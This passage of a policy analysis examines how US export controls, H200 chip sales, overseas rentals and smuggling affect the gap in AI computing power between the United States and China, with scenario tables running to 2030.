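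Restricting chip sales to Southeast Asia could reduce both rentals and smuggling, although smuggling might rise for a while if data centres that lost their Chinese tenants sold off their chips.

The figure of 6.0 million H100e assumes no remote access, but the November rule leaves some rentals open, including those inside the United States that Nanos and colleagues point out, and BIS can license others. If China does not replace the rentals it loses, its total under the rule should be between 6.0 and 8.8 million H100e. Replacing them would push the total higher within that range.

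### What large H200 sales would do

Selling chips to China narrows the gap, unless the sales only replace chips China would have obtained anyway. In a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire considered exports of 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He concluded that the 2026 exports alone would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

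In McGuire's high case, Huawei makes 1 million Ascend 910Cs and 1 million 950s in 2026, or about 1.3 million H100e in total, and 4 million 950s in 2027, or about 2 million H100e. Three million H200s would provide 3 million H100e, well above Huawei's output in either year. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided the H200s equally, each would get 750,000, enough for a data centre nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest operating when McGuire wrote.

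But Chinese companies would have struggled to pay for so many. At the reported price of $27,000 each, 3 million H200s would cost $81 billion, while Morgan Stanley put Chinese demand for all AI chips in 2026 at $50 billion. The US government later set a cap that allows no more than about 1 million, and Beijing has let in far fewer. McGuire's scenario is a better guide to what unrestricted sales might do over several years than to what the current policy could do in one year.

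Adding different numbers of H200s to the 4.6 million H100e expected at the end of 2026 shows how much the quantity matters:

| Additional H200s in use in China | Chinese developers' compute | US–China ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 million H100e | 8.0 |
| 600,000, the reported stockpile in Hong Kong | 5.2 million | 7.1 |
| 1 million, about the most the US cap allows | 5.6 million | 6.6 |
| 3 million, McGuire's scenario | 7.6 million | 4.9 |

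The Institute for Progress estimated a much larger effect because it compared only newly made chips. The ratio between two countries' production in a single year can change faster than the ratio between their total stocks, which include existing chips. The institute estimated that unlimited H200 sales would cut the American lead in compute made in 2026 from 21 times to between 1.3 and 4 times, measured at 8-bit precision. If American developers made full use of 4-bit arithmetic, the lead would fall from 49 times to between 2.1 and 6.7 times.

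Chinese demand accounts for much of the range. The institute assumed that companies would spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on Nvidia's B30A, a weaker Blackwell chip proposed for China, and that the Chinese government would add up to $15 billion in subsidies. It estimated that a training cluster of H200s costs about 50 percent more than an equally fast Blackwell cluster. A government determined to have one could still afford the higher price.

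The comparison also overstates the effect of H200 sales. The 21-fold and 49-fold leads come from scenarios without smuggling, while the scenarios with H200 sales include some smuggled Blackwells, so part of the fall in the American lead comes from smuggling. A better estimate would use the same amount of smuggling with and without H200 sales, unless the sales changed how much buyers smuggled.

### When chips for China mean fewer for Americans

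H200 sales to China could also narrow the gap by reducing the number of chips American customers get. Whether they do depends on where the H200s come from, according to a March 2026 analysis by the Institute for Progress. Selling a chip that is already in a warehouse leaves American customers with fewer chips only if one of them would have bought it at the price offered to China. Making a new chip for China leaves them with fewer if it uses scarce parts or factory time that would otherwise have gone into chips for them.

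The evidence that exporting existing H200s would take chips from American customers is weak. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s together fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But cloud customers still wanted to use such chips, and the typical price of renting an H200 rose over 2025 from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00. Some American companies might have bought H200s at $27,000, since online sellers charged $30,000 to $34,000, but large customers may already have been paying less than $27,000. BIS would need Nvidia's private prices and orders to find out.

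The evidence is much stronger for new production. TSMC's chief executive said in late 2025 that demand for its most advanced AI chipmaking capacity was three times what the company could supply, and all three major HBM manufacturers had sold out their 2026 production. In March 2026, Nvidia reportedly reused H200 capacity for its newer Vera Rubin chips, which also shows that the two compete for capacity.

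Four H200s use as much memory as three B200s. Because each B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200 at 8 bits, the institute calculates that the world loses 1.7 H100e of Blackwells for every H100e that China gains. By that measure, the 250,000 H200s Nvidia made for China in early 2026 used memory that could have gone into about 425,000 H100e of Blackwells. Few H200s have reached mainland China, so much of that memory may not have benefited anyone yet.

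However, the lost Blackwell production has little effect on the US–China ratio. If Nvidia made 1 million new H200s for China, it would give up about 1.7 million H100e of Blackwells. American buyers would have received about three-quarters of those, or 1.3 million H100e. Their total would fall from 37 million to 35.7 million H100e, and the ratio would be 6.4, compared with 6.6 if Nvidia sold existing stock. Nearly all the narrowing comes from China's gain. The lost production matters more to American companies waiting for chips than to the size of the national lead.

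The estimate of 1.7 also assumes that manufacturers cannot produce more of the memory that both chips use. The estimate should become less accurate as Nvidia moves to chips with newer memory. Two of the three HBM suppliers make the old and new types with the same production processes, so new H200s would still use capacity that could serve American customers, but the exchange rate would change.

### Whether sales keep China dependent

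Supporters of chip sales to China argue that sales have benefits apart from their effect on the gap. They say that if Chinese developers build their businesses on American chips, Nvidia earns revenue, Huawei loses customers, and Washington can later threaten to cut off supply. The Institute for Progress accepts that limited sales could, in theory, preserve American market share and hold back Chinese competitors. Rhodium Group describes the argument as a bet that dependence will turn into strategic leverage.

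The bet works only if Chinese companies buy American chips instead of Chinese ones. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H200 mostly adds to China's compute without reducing Huawei's sales. H200 sales could weaken Huawei later, when Chinese factories make enough chips that Huawei has to compete for customers, but Beijing can protect it then by requiring companies to buy Chinese chips.

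Beijing's behaviour suggests that it wants to depend less on American chips. It has turned away several Nvidia chips, including most of the licensed H200s, and the draft data centre plan that James describes would reserve 80 percent of the chips for Chinese suppliers.

Bargaining could explain some of the refusals. The Institute for Progress suggested that Beijing might be rejecting weaker chips to obtain the B30A. But Beijing still admitted very few H200s when Washington offered them. It may be holding out for Blackwells, but the longer it turns down chips that its companies badly want, the more likely it is that self-reliance is its main aim.

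Chinese companies, by contrast, have ordered Nvidia chips in huge numbers and rented about a million H100e abroad. They depend on these chips wherever Beijing permits it. After the November rule, Tencent and Alibaba immediately warned investors of delays and smaller plans, which showed that Washington can exploit this dependence.

That episode supports renting chips more than selling them, because Washington can stop a rental but cannot recall a chip once it is in China. The Institute for Security and Technology also warns that the conditions attached to H200 licences are hard to audit or enforce there. Large sales could create new competitors for American cloud companies. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned a large AI data centre abroad, but argued that plentiful H200s would let Chinese companies build some and offer compute to the rest of the world.

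Using the threat also weakens it. Chinese companies have reportedly begun moving part of their 2027 budgets to domestic chips and services. If the US government now invited them to rent from American companies again, they would have to consider how suddenly it might reverse that decision.

### Two scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group's December 2026 analysis, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, has the most detailed forecasts of how US policy would change the gap. In the first scenario, the Trump administration makes a deal that directs Chinese chip rentals through large American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce strict controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Each scenario has a version with slow growth in Chinese chip production and a version with fast growth.

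| US–China ratio | 2027 | 2030, slow growth in Chinese production | 2030, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The ratio divides the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is. It leaves out chips that American companies use abroad, which makes the American side look smaller. It also counts chips in the United States on both sides if Chinese firms rent them. Suppose US data centres held 70 units of compute, of which Chinese firms rented 5, and those firms had another 10 units elsewhere. This method would give a ratio of 70 to 15, or 4.7. Counting the rented chips only on the Chinese side would give 65 to 15, or 4.3.

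Rhodium describes strict enforcement as doubling the gap, from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. Comparing the two scenarios in the same year better measures the effect of policy. In 2027, the gap is 12 times under strict enforcement and 7 times under the deal. If the United States has about the same amount of compute in both scenarios, strict enforcement leaves Chinese firms with 58 percent of the compute they would have under the deal. The ledger based on the Institute for Progress's figures gives a similar result. Closing every foreign source in 2027 would leave Chinese developers with 4.6 million H100e instead of 8.8 million, or 52 percent as much.

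The 2030 ratios are easier to interpret upside down, as Chinese firms' compute relative to the amount in the United States:

| Chinese firms' compute in 2030 as a share of US compute | Slow growth in Chinese production | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 20% | 33% |
| Strict enforcement | 6% | 20% |

Fast growth in Chinese production and choosing the deal over strict enforcement each add 13 or 14 percentage points, regardless of the other. The two therefore matter about equally, as far as these rounded ratios can show. The fall from 17 to 5 looks much larger than the fall from 5 to 3 mainly because China starts with so little compute in the first case.

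If controls speed up Chinese chipmaking so much that strict enforcement causes fast growth and the deal ensures slow growth, the ratio in 2030 is 5 under either policy. Strict enforcement would still have given the United States a much larger lead in 2027, which matters a great deal to people who expect AI to begin improving itself within a few years. Supporters of the deal would point to the years after 2030, when a China with its own large chip industry would be much harder to restrain than one that rents from American companies. If controls have only a small effect on Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in 2030 as well.

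Rhodium Group thinks neither scenario will happen in full, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep gaining and losing influence. US policy is already mixed. In November the government restricted rentals and added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, which restricts US exports to them, but it has kept the rule that allows H200 sales. A partial policy gives Chinese companies more chances to replace what they lose, so its effect could be well below the midpoint between the two scenarios.

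If Washington enforces strict controls, the 2030 result depends most on Chinese production, which is very hard to forecast. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100e in 2028 if it has only Chinese memory, but 12 to 18 million in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production. By comparison, all the American chips that Chinese companies were expected to smuggle or import in 2027 total about 1.4 million H100e. Over several years, controls on the equipment that Chinese companies need to make HBM and processor dies could therefore affect the gap more than controls on the chips themselves.
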